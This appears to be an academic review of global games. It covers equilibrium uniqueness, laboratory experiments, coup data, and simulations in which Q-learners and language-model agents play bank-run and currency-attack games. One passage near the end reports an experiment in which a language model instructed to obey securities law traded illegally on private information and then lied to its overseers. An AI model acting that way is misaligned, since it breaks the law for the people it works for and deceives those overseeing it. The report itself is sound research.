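Bergemann and Morris show how to compute at once all the outcomes that could occur under any information the players might have, which avoids having to guess what the players know. These are the outcomes that a mediator who knows the state could produce by privately recommending an action to each player, provided the players would be willing to follow the recommendations.

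For two airlines with *c* = 1 and *b* = −1, this gives a useful forecast. Let θ be 1.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. An airline that enters alone earns 0.2 when θ is 1.2 and 0.8 when θ is 1.8. If both enter, each loses 0.8 or 0.2 respectively. An airline will not follow advice to enter if entering loses money on average. To make both enter as often as possible, the mediator sends both in only when θ is 1.8, when they lose least, and sends in one of them the rest of the time. Both then enter 42% of the time, which is the maximum under any information. By a similar calculation, the probability that neither enters is also at most 42%, so the average number of entrants is between 0.58 and 1.42 whatever the airlines know.

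With complements, the same method can fail to narrow the forecast at all. In the investment game at θ = 0.4, for example, the probability that both players act can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Getting to the equilibrium

Even if the analyst has the players' beliefs right, the players still have to reach the equilibrium. When uniqueness is proved by iterated deletion of dominated strategies, or by showing that the best-response map is a contraction, simple adjustment by the players also leads to the equilibrium, as in the examples with widely spread types. Other proofs of uniqueness don't guarantee that it will.

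Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each chooses the best response to what the other did last time. If both start with heads, the player who wants a match stays with heads and the other switches to tails. Next both show tails, then the first player shows tails and the second heads, and then both show heads again. All four combinations occur equally often, as they would in equilibrium, so the averages over many rounds would look as if the players were randomising, even though each round determines the next.

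Private information does not necessarily stop this. Take the two-player example with *c* = 1, but let *b* be 1 for player 1, who wants to do what the other does, and −1 for player 2, who wants to do the opposite. Their types are independent and spread evenly over a range of width *W*, centred on 0.5 for player 1 and on 1.5 for player 2. Player 1's best cut-off rises with player 2's, while player 2's falls as player 1's rises, so only one pair of cut-offs can be best responses to each other. In this equilibrium, each player acts when its type is above the centre of its range, whatever *W* is. As before, the table starts from a slightly wrong guess and shows cut-offs relative to the centre.

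| | *W* = 2 | *W* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about player 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Player 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Player 2 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Player 1 | −0.005 | Always acts |
| Player 2 | 0.0025 | Never acts |
| Player 1 | 0.00125 | Never acts |
| Player 2 | −0.0006 | Always acts |

With *W* = 2, the players approach the equilibrium. With *W* = 0.5, they end up in the cycle of matching pennies and stay there. The behavior changes at *W* = 1, which is also where Mason and Valentinyi's condition begins to hold. Below *W* = 1, both actions are rationalizable for every type, so neither reasoning nor this kind of adjustment leads players to the unique equilibrium.

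### The jump at the cut-off

Global games avoid this problem because deletion leads to their equilibrium, but the forecast can be extremely sensitive to the state. In the investment game with many players, each player acts when their signal is above 1/2. The share who act depends on how far θ is from 1/2, relative to the size of the errors in the signals.

| State θ | Share acting, errors of 0.1 | Share acting, errors of 0.01 |
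|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 42% | 2% |
| 0.49 | 46% | 16% |
| 0.51 | 54% | 84% |
| 0.52 | 58% | 98% |

An analyst needs a more precise estimate of θ when the players' own information is more precise. Suppose the analyst estimates θ at 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02, which leaves a 31% chance that θ is below 1/2. If the players' errors are 0.1, this hardly matters, because about half of them act in either case. If the errors are 0.01, the analyst may predict that most players will act when almost none do. The selection argument relies on small errors, which also make the share of players who act change sharply near θ = 1/2.

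Watching how close θ is to the cut-off may not be enough to forecast what players do either. In *Crises* (2016), Morris and Yildiz study players whose fundamentals change over time, with extreme changes more common than under a normal distribution. Most players switch actions when the fundamentals reach a critical level, but a large shock that hits everyone can make them switch earlier. After such a shock, players are less sure whether their own payoffs are higher or lower than other players', so their rank beliefs change along with the fundamentals.

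### Experiments with people

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had students play a speculative attack game in the laboratory. The design and figures here come from an earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001, revised 2002). They ran 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. In each situation, students chose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 and a risky option, which paid *Y* if enough of the 15 chose it and nothing otherwise. *Y* was drawn uniformly between 10 and 90, and a higher *Y* required fewer players. A *Y* of 50 required eight players in most sessions and five in four easier sessions. In 13 sessions everyone saw *Y*, and in the other 12 each student saw a private signal within 10 of it.

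With public information, theory allows almost any threshold. When the safe payoff was 20 and the risky option needed more players to succeed, there were equilibria in which everyone chose the risky option and in which nobody did, for any *Y* between 20 and 76. With private signals, there is a single equilibrium. Each observed threshold in the table is the value of *Y* above which the risky option succeeded, averaged over sessions.

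| Safe payoff and players needed | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, more needed | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 20, fewer needed | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 50, more needed | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |
| 50, fewer needed | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |

About 92% of first-time participants' strategies were thresholds that avoided dominated choices. The theory correctly predicted which way thresholds moved when the safe payoff or the required number of players changed, but it predicted their levels less accurately. When the safe payoff was 50, students began taking the risk at values 8 to 11 points lower than predicted, closer to the threshold of 50 that would have been best for everyone.

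Public information did not make behaviour erratic, although the theory of several equilibria suggests it would. Thresholds differed between sessions about as much with public as with private information. Within a session, the range of *Y* in which the risky option sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed was on average 2.6 points wide with public information and 3.7 with private signals, though this difference is barely significant at the 10% level. The published article concludes that behaviour was about as predictable with public information, where the game has several equilibria, as with private information, where it has one.

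Public information lowered thresholds by about 2.5 points. When the safe payoff was 20, the order of play had a larger effect, with thresholds about 5 points lower in groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50. The theory predicts one threshold regardless of history, but these groups seem to have learnt from their earlier success that they could trust one another to take the risk.

Students may also have been using the Laplacian shortcut, which assumes that the share of other players who act is equally likely to take any value. It is hard to distinguish this from equilibrium play in these experiments because all the players had the same payoffs. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) gave players different payoffs, so that the two predictions differed, and found that the shortcut predicted individual choices better than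 equilibrium did.

The theory fits experiments with pairs of players less well. Szkup and Trevino recruited 202 students at New York University for *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. Each student played 50 rounds with the same partner. The state was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. A player who acted paid 18 and received the value of the state if it was positive and the partner also acted. If the state was above 100, a player received its value even when acting alone. Some groups saw the state exactly, while others saw it with small, medium or large private errors.

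| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

The students acted more readily when their signals were accurate than when they were inaccurate, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In theory, players with poor signals rely on the favourable average state and act readily. As signals improve, uncertainty about the other player makes them more cautious, and the threshold approaches the risk-dominant 36. But when the students saw the state exactly, over 77% of them used the threshold of 18, the best one for both players. Students whose signals had small errors earned 34.5 per round on average, whereas equilibrium play would have earned them 23.6.

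To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked further groups what they believed. The students estimated the state fairly well, but they were too optimistic that their partner would act when signals were accurate, and too pessimistic when signals were inaccurate. People seem to treat certainty about the state as certainty about what others will do. The cut-off gives a rough estimate of this optimism. When signal errors are small, a player at the cut-off is indifferent if the cut-off times the probability that the partner acts equals the cost of 18. A cut-off of 27.6 therefore implies a probability of 65%, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

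Playing repeatedly with the same partner might explain some of this cooperation, but Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds when signals were accurate and partners changed every round. The number of players probably matters more. In earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Heinemann and colleagues review, pairs settled on the best outcome even under unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had coordinated well in other versions of the game. So small groups can do better than a model with one equilibrium predicts, but large groups may not.

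### Estimating a global game from coups

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom see the players' signals or even the state. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) nonetheless estimates a global game from data on coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. Of the 10,764 country-years in the data, 839 had at least one coup attempt and 376 had a successful one. The model resembles the earlier currency attack. Citizens see private signals of the regime's strength, and a coup succeeds if the share who join at least matches that strength.

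If the signals are almost perfect, the model has the jump described above. When the gain from success is *b* times the loss from failure, everyone joins if the regime's strength is at most *b*/(1 + *b*), and nobody joins otherwise. With *b* = 2, everyone joins against a regime of strength 0.66 and nobody joins against one of strength 0.67. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this fits real coups poorly, and also estimate a version with noisier signals.

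That version requires the number of participants, which the data do not record. The paper therefore treats coups coded as conspiratorial as having less than 10% participation, and those coded as popular as having more than 90%. All 198 conspiratorial coups failed, while 71 of the 82 popular ones succeeded. The other 559 fall in between, and 55% of them succeeded.

The estimates separate what makes a coup attractive from what makes it succeed. Coup attempts are more frequent in countries that are poorer, grow more slowly, have younger regimes or are less democratic. The results for regime strength are weaker and partly puzzling, because regimes with more measures meant to prevent coups have lower estimated strength. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because threatened governments adopt more of these measures. In a simulation, raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation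 reduces the number of coups by 7%. They offer such simulations as illustrations and do not claim to show what causes coups.

The results depend heavily on several assumptions. The model assumes that an attempt occurs whenever success would bring a positive average benefit, so neither the regime's strength nor the difficulty of coordinating ever deters one. It also assumes that the measures against coups can affect a regime's strength but not the rewards of overthrowing it. The simplest version reproduces the average frequency of attempts and successes, but it has a free constant for each, so this agreement does not test the theory.

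The paper also assumes that there is a single equilibrium. If the regime's strength has a standard deviation of 1 given what everyone knows, the familiar condition on public and private precision guarantees a single equilibrium when the signals' errors have a standard deviation of at most √(2π), or about 2.5. The estimates are about 1.0 without explanatory variables and typically 1.75 with them, which is within the limit. But the method computes the likelihood of each coup as if there were one equilibrium, so a good fit cannot show that there was only one. The estimated size of the errors also depends on where the paper draws the line between small and large coups, and it rises when the cutoffs are 5% and 95%. Part of the evidence for this estimate comes from coups whose size and outcome do not match, such as popular ones that failed, and only three of the 398 coups in the sample behind the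 preferred estimates are of this kind.

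## What learning algorithms and language models do in these games

Simulations with AI agents avoid some of the problems of the coup data, because the experimenter sets the state and the signals and can run the same game many times. If each agent has a private signal and theory predicts a single cut-off, a simulation can test whether the agents find it. It can only show which equilibrium the agents select when they all know the state and the game has several equilibria. The games in this section all have strategic complements, so we can't infer from the results how such agents would behave on a congested road or in a market with room for one firm.

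Some of the agents are Q-learning algorithms, which start with no knowledge of the game. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to learn more. Other agents are large language models, which read a description of the game and reason about it in text before they choose.

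### A fund that investors can leave early

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, compared the two kinds of agent in a model of a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay until later. Redeeming pays 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each redemption leaves less for those who stay. If *W* other investors redeem, staying pays

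2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where θ is the strength of the economy, between 0 and 1.

Redeeming is best for an investor if θ is below 0.5, even if everyone else stays, and staying is best if θ is above about 0.76, even if all 29 others redeem. Between these values, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria when everyone knows θ. If each investor instead sees θ with a small private error, there is a single cut-off, and investors redeem when their signal is below it. Under the Laplacian belief that every number of other redemptions is equally likely, the cut-off is 0.572.

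Anand and colleagues ran the game at 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1. As a check, they first had an investor decide alone. Both kinds of agent switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.5, as they should.

### Q-learners that redeem too often

The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds in each of 25 independent runs. After each round, a Q-learner updated its estimate for the action it had taken to 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. Each Q-learner made about 100,000 random choices, which became rarer over time.

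When the investors knew θ, they all redeemed below a certain value and all stayed above it, and this value was the same from run to run. Anand and colleagues put it at 0.558, the best cut-off for an investor who thinks each of the others decides by tossing a coin, and identify this with the risk-dominant equilibrium. With 30 investors, this belief differs slightly from the one behind the global-games cut-off of 0.572, because it makes about 14 or 15 other redemptions by far the most likely outcome. But the two cut-offs are closer together than neighbouring values of θ in the simulations, so we can hardly tell from the results which one fits better. In either case, the Q-learners consistently selected one equilibrium where theory allows two.

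In a second version, the fund earns its full return with probability θ and otherwise defaults, leaving investors who stay with nothing. The average payoffs are the same as before, so theory predicts the same behaviour from investors who care only about averages. But the Q-learners kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85. Between 0.76 and 0.85, staying is the better choice whatever the others do, so redeeming in that range is not an equilibrium of any kind.

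The way Q-learners estimate payoffs explains the mistake. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 2 four times out of five, or 1.6 on average. But five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The investor then redeems, and because redeeming gives it no new information about staying, the estimate remains too low unless a random choice happens to correct it. The chance that five given rounds all end in default is 1 in 3,125, but training lasts long enough for such runs to occur. Each investor who redeems also reduces what the others get from staying.

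This is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on a cold one. Further simulations support this explanation. At θ = 0.8, the investors first learnt to stay and later drifted back to redeeming. They drifted back sooner when each new payoff had more weight, and the slowest learners were still staying when the simulation ended. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with average returns unchanged, the value of θ at which investors switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 0.2, to below 0.76. This value rose to about 0.95 when all the investors could leave and the fund could run out of money.

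Earlier work on Q-learning mostly raised the concern that learners would settle on behavior that benefits all of them. For example, Calvano and colleagues (2020), cited by Anand and colleagues, found that Q-learners in a repeated pricing game learn to keep prices above the competitive level. In the fund, the Q-learners also end up choosing the same action, but it is the one that pays them less.

The experiments with private signals test the prediction of a single equilibrium. Without default risk and with signal errors of at most 0.01, redemptions switched sharply near the predicted cut-off. With errors of up to 0.05, the Q-learners redeemed more than predicted. Investors with low signals redeem, which reduces the payoffs of those who stay, and those investors learn to value staying less. The share of investors redeeming settled at an intermediate level, which it did not do with default risk.

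*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the work, describes Q-learners as unresponsive to private signals, but in the working paper they were more sensitive than language models to the signals' precision. The description may refer to the version with default risk, where Q-learners with precise signals redeemed at almost every value of θ.

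### Language models that expect different things of one another

The language-model investors all ran on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025. Each of the 30 investors was a separate call to the model with the same prompt, and the researchers ran three rounds. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

When the prompt stated θ, every investor redeemed if θ was below 0.5, and all stayed if it was above the upper bound. Between those values, some redeemed and some stayed. This split is not a pure-strategy equilibrium, because one of the two groups would always have done better by switching.

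At θ = 0.55, for example, staying pays more than redeeming only if at most 13 of the other 29 investors redeem. The investors calculated such break-even numbers almost exactly. In the version with default risk, the numbers in their reasoning averaged 13.6 at this θ, against a correct value of 13.3, and matched the correct values at every other θ in the middle range. But the investors disagreed about what the others would do. They stayed if they expected the others to settle on the better outcome, and redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, gave each action equal odds, or considered only the worst case.

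Each investor's choice was reasonable given its own expectation, but the expectations could not all be right. The investors were copies of one model with identical instructions, and Anand and colleagues attribute the differences to tiny numerical variations between calls. So using the same model for every investor does not ensure that they act alike, at least when the game offers several reasonable ways to think about it. (The researchers used another language model to extract these expectations from the investors' written reasoning, which assumes that the reasoning reflects what determined the choice.)

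Default risk had almost no effect on the language models' choices, because they calculated average payoffs from the prompt instead of learning from individual defaults. But fewer investors redeemed when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund or money. Anand and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models cautious and that financial language brings out this caution. A third prompt, which told the story in ordinary language with dollar amounts, gave about the same results as the original. Changing the wording does not change the equilibria, so an analyst who knew only the payoffs would have missed the effect of the neutral prompt.

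### Language models with private signals

In the private-signal version, each investor's prompt said that every θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely and included a signal of θ with an error of at most 0.01 or 0.05. Redemptions now followed the theory closely at both levels of error. As the theory predicts, investors also redeemed more when the fund's assets were harder to sell. The predicted cut-off rises from 0.513 when paying out 1 requires selling assets worth 1.05 to 0.607 when it requires selling assets worth 1.35.

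The written reasoning was also much more uniform. In one round with θ = 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05, all 30 investors expected the others to follow a cut-off rule. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed. Anand and colleagues attribute this split to differences in the investors' signals. Under the paper's formula, about 21 or 22 investors should redeem on average in this state. Sixteen is rather low, but a single draw of 30 signals is weak evidence of a departure from the theory.

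This directly tests the unique equilibrium, and the language models did well, but they may have recognised a textbook problem. Some explicitly identified it as a global game. Anand and colleagues argue that the models weren't simply recalling a known solution, because their expectations were mixed when θ was known. However, textbooks analyse that version in several ways, including the best outcome for everyone, the safest choice and equal odds, so recall could produce the same mixture. The alternative prompts would have helped to settle this, but the researchers used them only when investors knew θ. They mention combining the story prompt with private signals as a possible follow-up, and predict that the models' expectations would vary more if the prompt didn't explain how the signals work.

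The result shows that one model can find the equilibrium when it gets the full rules of the game. Agents in real markets rarely receive an exact description of everyone's signals, so the result does not establish that private noise would coordinate them in practice.

### Two Q-learners attacking a currency

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, tested whether Q-learners find the equilibrium of a two-player global game. Szkup and Trevino gave the same game to students. Attacking costs 18, and a lone attacker succeeds only if the state is above 100. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and each session normally continued until neither player's choices had changed for a long time. The Q-learners gave each new payoff a weight of 1%, so they adjusted more slowly than the fund's investors.

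In one set of simulations, the state stayed the same throughout a session, so the players could learn its effect on their payoffs. "Both attack" and "neither attacks" are equilibria when the state is between 18 and 100. The Q-learners almost always ended up attacking when the state was well above 36 and rarely attacked when it was below 36. They therefore selected the risk-dominant equilibrium, as the fund's investors did when there was no default risk.

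In the main simulations, the state changed every round and the players saw only noisy signals of it. A Q-learner needs a limited number of situations to learn about, so Yang divided the signals into between 10 and 90 equally likely intervals. With 90 intervals, the cut-offs were as follows.

| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted, private signals | Learned, private signals | Learned, public signal |
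|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 26.8 | 32.4 |

With private signals, the learned cut-offs fell as the errors grew, unlike the students' cut-offs. Theory predicts a much larger fall. With errors of 10 and 20, each player could have gained by attacking at somewhat lower signals.

The close match at an error of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang treats the equilibrium as unique, but dividing signals into intervals can bring back several equilibria, as whole-number counts did in Vasconcelos and Touri's model. Near the predicted cut-off, each interval is about 1.5 wide, so with an error of 1 the two signals fall in the same interval more than a third of the time. A calculation from the game's payoffs suggests that any cut-off between about 26 and 56 is then an equilibrium, so the simulation shows which of these equilibria the Q-learners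 select. With errors of 10 and 20, the equilibrium cut-offs lie within about three points of each other, so these settings test a nearly unique prediction. The Q-learners missed it by about 6 and 9 points.

### Why the learned values are biased

In equilibrium, a player compares what its actions would earn against the other player's actual strategy, whereas a Q-learner compares averages of its own past payoffs, many from when the other player behaved differently.

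Suppose the errors are 20, player 1 sees a signal of 22, and player 2 currently attacks only at high signals. Player 1's attacks at 22 often fail, and it loses 18 each time. Its estimated payoff for attacking there may fall below zero, the payoff for not attacking. It then stops attacking at this signal, except when it makes a random choice, so it is slow to notice if player 2 becomes more willing to attack. Player 2 has the same problem, so each player's reluctance to attack keeps the other's estimate low. Yang adds that a Q-learner does not reason about what the other player believes, so it can discover that a lower cut-off would earn more only by attacking at lower signals.

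The random choices early in training probably contribute to these results. At that stage, the other player attacks about half the time whatever its signal. Against such an opponent, attacking breaks even at signals of about 36, 35.4 and 33.5 for errors of 1, 10 and 20. With the two larger errors, the learned cut-offs lie between these break-even signals and the equilibrium, as if the Q-learners had started near the break-even signals and stopped before reaching the equilibrium. With an error of 1, the break-even signal is almost the same as the equilibrium cut-off, so even a poor learning process would end up close to it.

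The learning rate can matter more than the accuracy of the signals. When Yang raised the weight of each new payoff from 1% to 10%, the cut-offs for errors of 1, 10 and 20 became 41.8, 51.5 and 63.2, so they now rose as the signals got worse, the opposite of what theory predicts. Less experimentation also made the Q-learners more cautious in most settings. The game and its equilibrium were the same in all these cases, so an analyst could not forecast what the algorithms would do without knowing how the programmers had configured them.

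### Public signals and irrelevant noise

When both players saw the same noisy signal, the cut-offs varied more from session to session. With an error of 20, their standard deviation was 1.7, compared with 0.8 for private signals, and the average cut-off was also higher. Yang concludes that noisy public information makes attacks less likely but harder to predict, and sees this as a trade-off for regulators.

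The cut-offs still hardly varied compared with the range that theory allows. With a public signal and an error of 20, any cut-off between about 11 and 87 can be an equilibrium, but the Q-learners' cut-offs clustered around 32.4. At all three levels of error, the average cut-off was about one point below the risk-dominant one. The students in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment also behaved fairly predictably in a game with several equilibria.

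When the players had both a private and a public signal of equal accuracy, they reacted more strongly to the public one. The difference was negligible for errors of 1. For errors of 20, the estimated reaction to the public signal was about 23% stronger with 90 intervals. With 10 intervals, it was more than four times as strong for one of the players. Players in equilibrium also give public signals extra weight in coordination games, so the stronger reaction is not necessarily a mistake.

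Yang then replaced the signals with random numbers unrelated to the state. When both players saw the same number, they learnt to always attack, whatever the number was. This is the best rule for players with no information about the state. Attacking gains such a player about 2 on average even if the other never attacks, because the state is above 100 often enough, and about 36 if the other always attacks. Yang interprets the result as coordination on irrelevant news, but the players were ignoring the number.

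The results with private random numbers are better evidence of a problem. Each player saw its own number, and some learnt to attack when the number was low and to hold back when it was high. Holding back was a mistake, because attacking has a higher average payoff at every number. The Q-learners apparently treated chance differences in their past payoffs as information.

### Bank runs that unfold over several rounds

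The fund's investors decided once, but depositors and lenders often watch a crisis develop. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built a simulator called FRAIL, in which each language model's decisions change the financial conditions the others face in the next round. They tested seven models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. They ran each version five times with each model, and all the agents in a run used the same model.

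In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays from its cash first, then sells assets at a discount. It fails if it can't pay a withdrawal or if its assets no longer cover what it owes. In the debt game, eight lenders decide whether to demand repayment or extend their loans as the loans fall due over seven rounds. In the crowdfunding game, 15 investors can each pledge one unit, and the project needs 14 units to start. Fu and colleagues chose the numbers so that each project or institution could succeed if enough agents took part, but could also fail.

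Without a way to make commitments, 77% of bank-run episodes and 83% of debt episodes ended in failure, while 23% of crowdfunding projects failed to start. Crowdfunding is more forgiving because an investor who waits does not damage the project, whereas a depositor who withdraws forces the bank to sell assets. Investors also get their money back if the project never starts.

The bank-run figure is based on 35 episodes, and the bank failed in 27 of them. It failed in all five episodes for each of four models, but in only seven of the 15 episodes for the other three, so the outcome depended a good deal on the model.

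The way agents made decisions may also have contributed. Each agent reported a probability for each action instead of choosing one, and the simulator used those probabilities to draw the action at random. A depositor who reported a 10% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds would withdraw at some point with probability 72%. Agents that considered withdrawal unlikely in any given round could therefore still cause a run.

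Fu and colleagues then let the agents make binding commitments in three ways. The bank, borrower or founder could pay agents to commit, ask them to commit without pay, or leave them to form a coalition themselves. Coalitions worked best for the bank, reducing failures from 27 episodes (77%) to nine (26%). Unpaid commitments worked best in the debt game. Payments also helped on average, but attracted fewer commitments early on. In the successful runs, many agents committed before withdrawals or repayments could set off more of the same.

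The coalitions helped depositors agree on one of the original game's outcomes, but they also changed the game. The simulator prevented members from withdrawing without notice. Some of the fall in failures must come from this restriction, because members could not withdraw committed deposits during a run while the commitment lasted.

FRAIL measures how fragile these systems are and how commitments affect them. In the basic version, agents see their own position and the bank's public finances from the previous round, but no noisy private signal of a common state, so the failure rates can't be used to test whether the agents would reach the single equilibrium of a global game. Fu and colleagues also mention Ruaño and Rajan (2026), who used language models as depositors to study how withdrawals spread through social contact.

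## Do deployments of many AI agents meet the conditions?

In the experiments with learning algorithms and language models, researchers set the payoffs and decided what each agent could see. Nobody does this for agents that work for different customers and firms. An analyst has to check each assumption of a uniqueness theorem before using it to forecast these agents' behaviour.

Few agents act on their own yet, at least in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, published a survey of financial firms in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within defined limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy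 and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures describe only the firms that took part. Because few agents act on their own, most of the evidence on the assumptions comes from tests and models.

### Stable payoffs and best responses

The theorems assume that each player has fixed payoffs and responds to them as well as it can. An AI agent's goals depend on its training and its instructions, and its developer can change both quickly. If many agents run on the same base model (a general-purpose model that firms adapt for their own products), a single update can change them all. The wording of a prompt can also affect what agents choose, even when the payoffs stay the same. In the fund experiment, fewer language models redeemed when the prompt didn't mention money.

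An agent may also pursue a different goal from the one its operator gave it. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model was told to make profits and obey securities law. The model illegally traded on private information it received, then lied to its overseers.

An analyst can measure an agent's responses without determining its goals. The analyst tells the agent what share of the others will act, varies that share, and records the cut-off type at which the agent switches. Suppose a rise of 10 percentage points in the share moves the cut-off by 0.02. Then *b*, measured in units of type, has a size of 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. If types are independent and their density is at most 3 near the cut-off, others' behaviour has at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times the influence of the agent's own type. Mason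 and Valentinyi's condition holds because this is below 1. Repeating the test after every update would show whether the condition still holds.

Such tests are easier with software than with people, because an experimenter can run the same agent a thousand times with slightly different inputs. The language models in the fund also calculated almost exactly how many redemptions would make it unprofitable to stay invested. But their prompt gave them the full rules, while an agent managing a real account has to guess most of them.

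### What an agent knows that the others do not

An agent's decision has to depend more on something particular to its user or data than on the other agents. A customer who must pay rent on Friday has a reason to move money, and one whose whole deposit is insured has a reason to leave it, and these reasons have little to do with other depositors. Other reasons, such as differences in yield or signs of financial strain, are the same for everyone, and any agent that looks for them can find them. In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed agents that move deposits. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he had in mind agents that notice these differences or signs and move deposits automatically.

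Two copies of one model with the same instructions and the same data have no private information. Whatever one copy can work out about a bank, the other can too, and if each knows it faces a copy, each also knows that the other can do this. The investment game at a state of 0.4 then has two equilibria again, "both act" and "neither acts". In the airline example at *t* = 1.5, copies that always choose alike either both enter and lose money or both stay out, so they cannot reach either of the equilibria in which one airline enters alone.

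Copies can still act differently, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. This randomness lets two airline agents play the equilibrium in which each enters with probability one half. Unlike a private signal, however, a random draw changes an agent's action without changing which action is better for that agent.

The difference matters for uniqueness. Suppose that in the investment game at 0.4, each copy tosses a coin with some probability and otherwise does what it intends. Acting is worthwhile if the other copy acts at least 60% of the time, and a copy that intends to act will do so that often if it tosses the coin in no more than 80% of cases. "Both act" therefore remains an equilibrium even with that much random sampling, whereas a private error of 0.01 in what each copy sees would eliminate it.

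Sampling can lead to a single forecast in another way, if agents are more likely, but not certain, to choose the better action. Suppose the probability that an agent invests is a logistic function of its expected payoff from investing. The investment game then has only one self-consistent probability at every state, provided an agent that expects to gain 0.4 invests no more than 83% of the time. This forecast relies on agents making frequent mistakes, which developers will try to remove.

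In an intermediate case, two copies might sample different written analyses of the same bank accounts and each act on its own. Their estimates then work like private signals, but only while the copies ignore that the estimates differ by chance. More careful copies would each average many analyses and arrive at nearly the same estimate.

Agents with different users are much more likely to meet the theory's conditions. Bank customers differ in their balances, payment dates and patience, and an agent may have access to records that no other agent sees. The theorems of Mason and Valentinyi, Ui, and Su and Xu can use such differences without assuming complements, so an analyst can apply them to congestion and competition as well as to runs.

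### How alike are different models?

If the actions are substitutes, one agent's type should also reveal little about another's. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the opposite in finance, because successful model designs spread, training data overlap, and vendors such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global sell the same data to many institutions. Smaller firms also buy ready-made systems from a few suppliers. These are plausible reasons for similarity, but the paper does not measure how similar the agents are.

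Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (On questions with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.) Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, accounted for accurate models agreeing because they are right, and also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

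These agreement rates don't measure the correlation between deployed agents' types, because the models all answered the same questions, while deployed agents have different users and see different data. For example, suppose an agent's type is the sum of three independent parts: an error shared by all the agents, with a standard deviation of 0.3; an error from the agent's own data, with a standard deviation of 0.1; and what its user needs. If all users need the same thing, the correlation between two agents' types is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. If their needs vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, it falls to 0.09/0.46, or about 0.2. The same models can therefore have highly correlated types in one deployment and nearly independent types in another.

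### Dispersion and the distribution of types

Variety among users helps only if it leaves few agents close to switching. A developer could estimate how many are close to switching by rerunning its agents on slightly altered inputs, but it would learn only about its own customers' agents.

Nobody has a full count of the agents either. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr said large banks already see agents attempting transactions in customers' accounts and cannot verify whether the agents are genuine or have the customer's consent. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a registry in which financial institutions would list the AI systems they use in critical functions. It would help show which models the institutions share, but it would omit agents that customers run at home.

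The agents themselves also need roughly correct beliefs about one another. Copies of the same base model learnt from the same text, so they may have more similar expectations than a group of people would, which makes a common prior more plausible. If agents choose quantities, Su and Xu's bound allows for some error in the assumed distribution, as long as the agents don't react too strongly to each other.

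### Shared signals and messages

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. For coordination games, Dahleh and colleagues' formula can quantify these connections using the probability that two random players share a signal.

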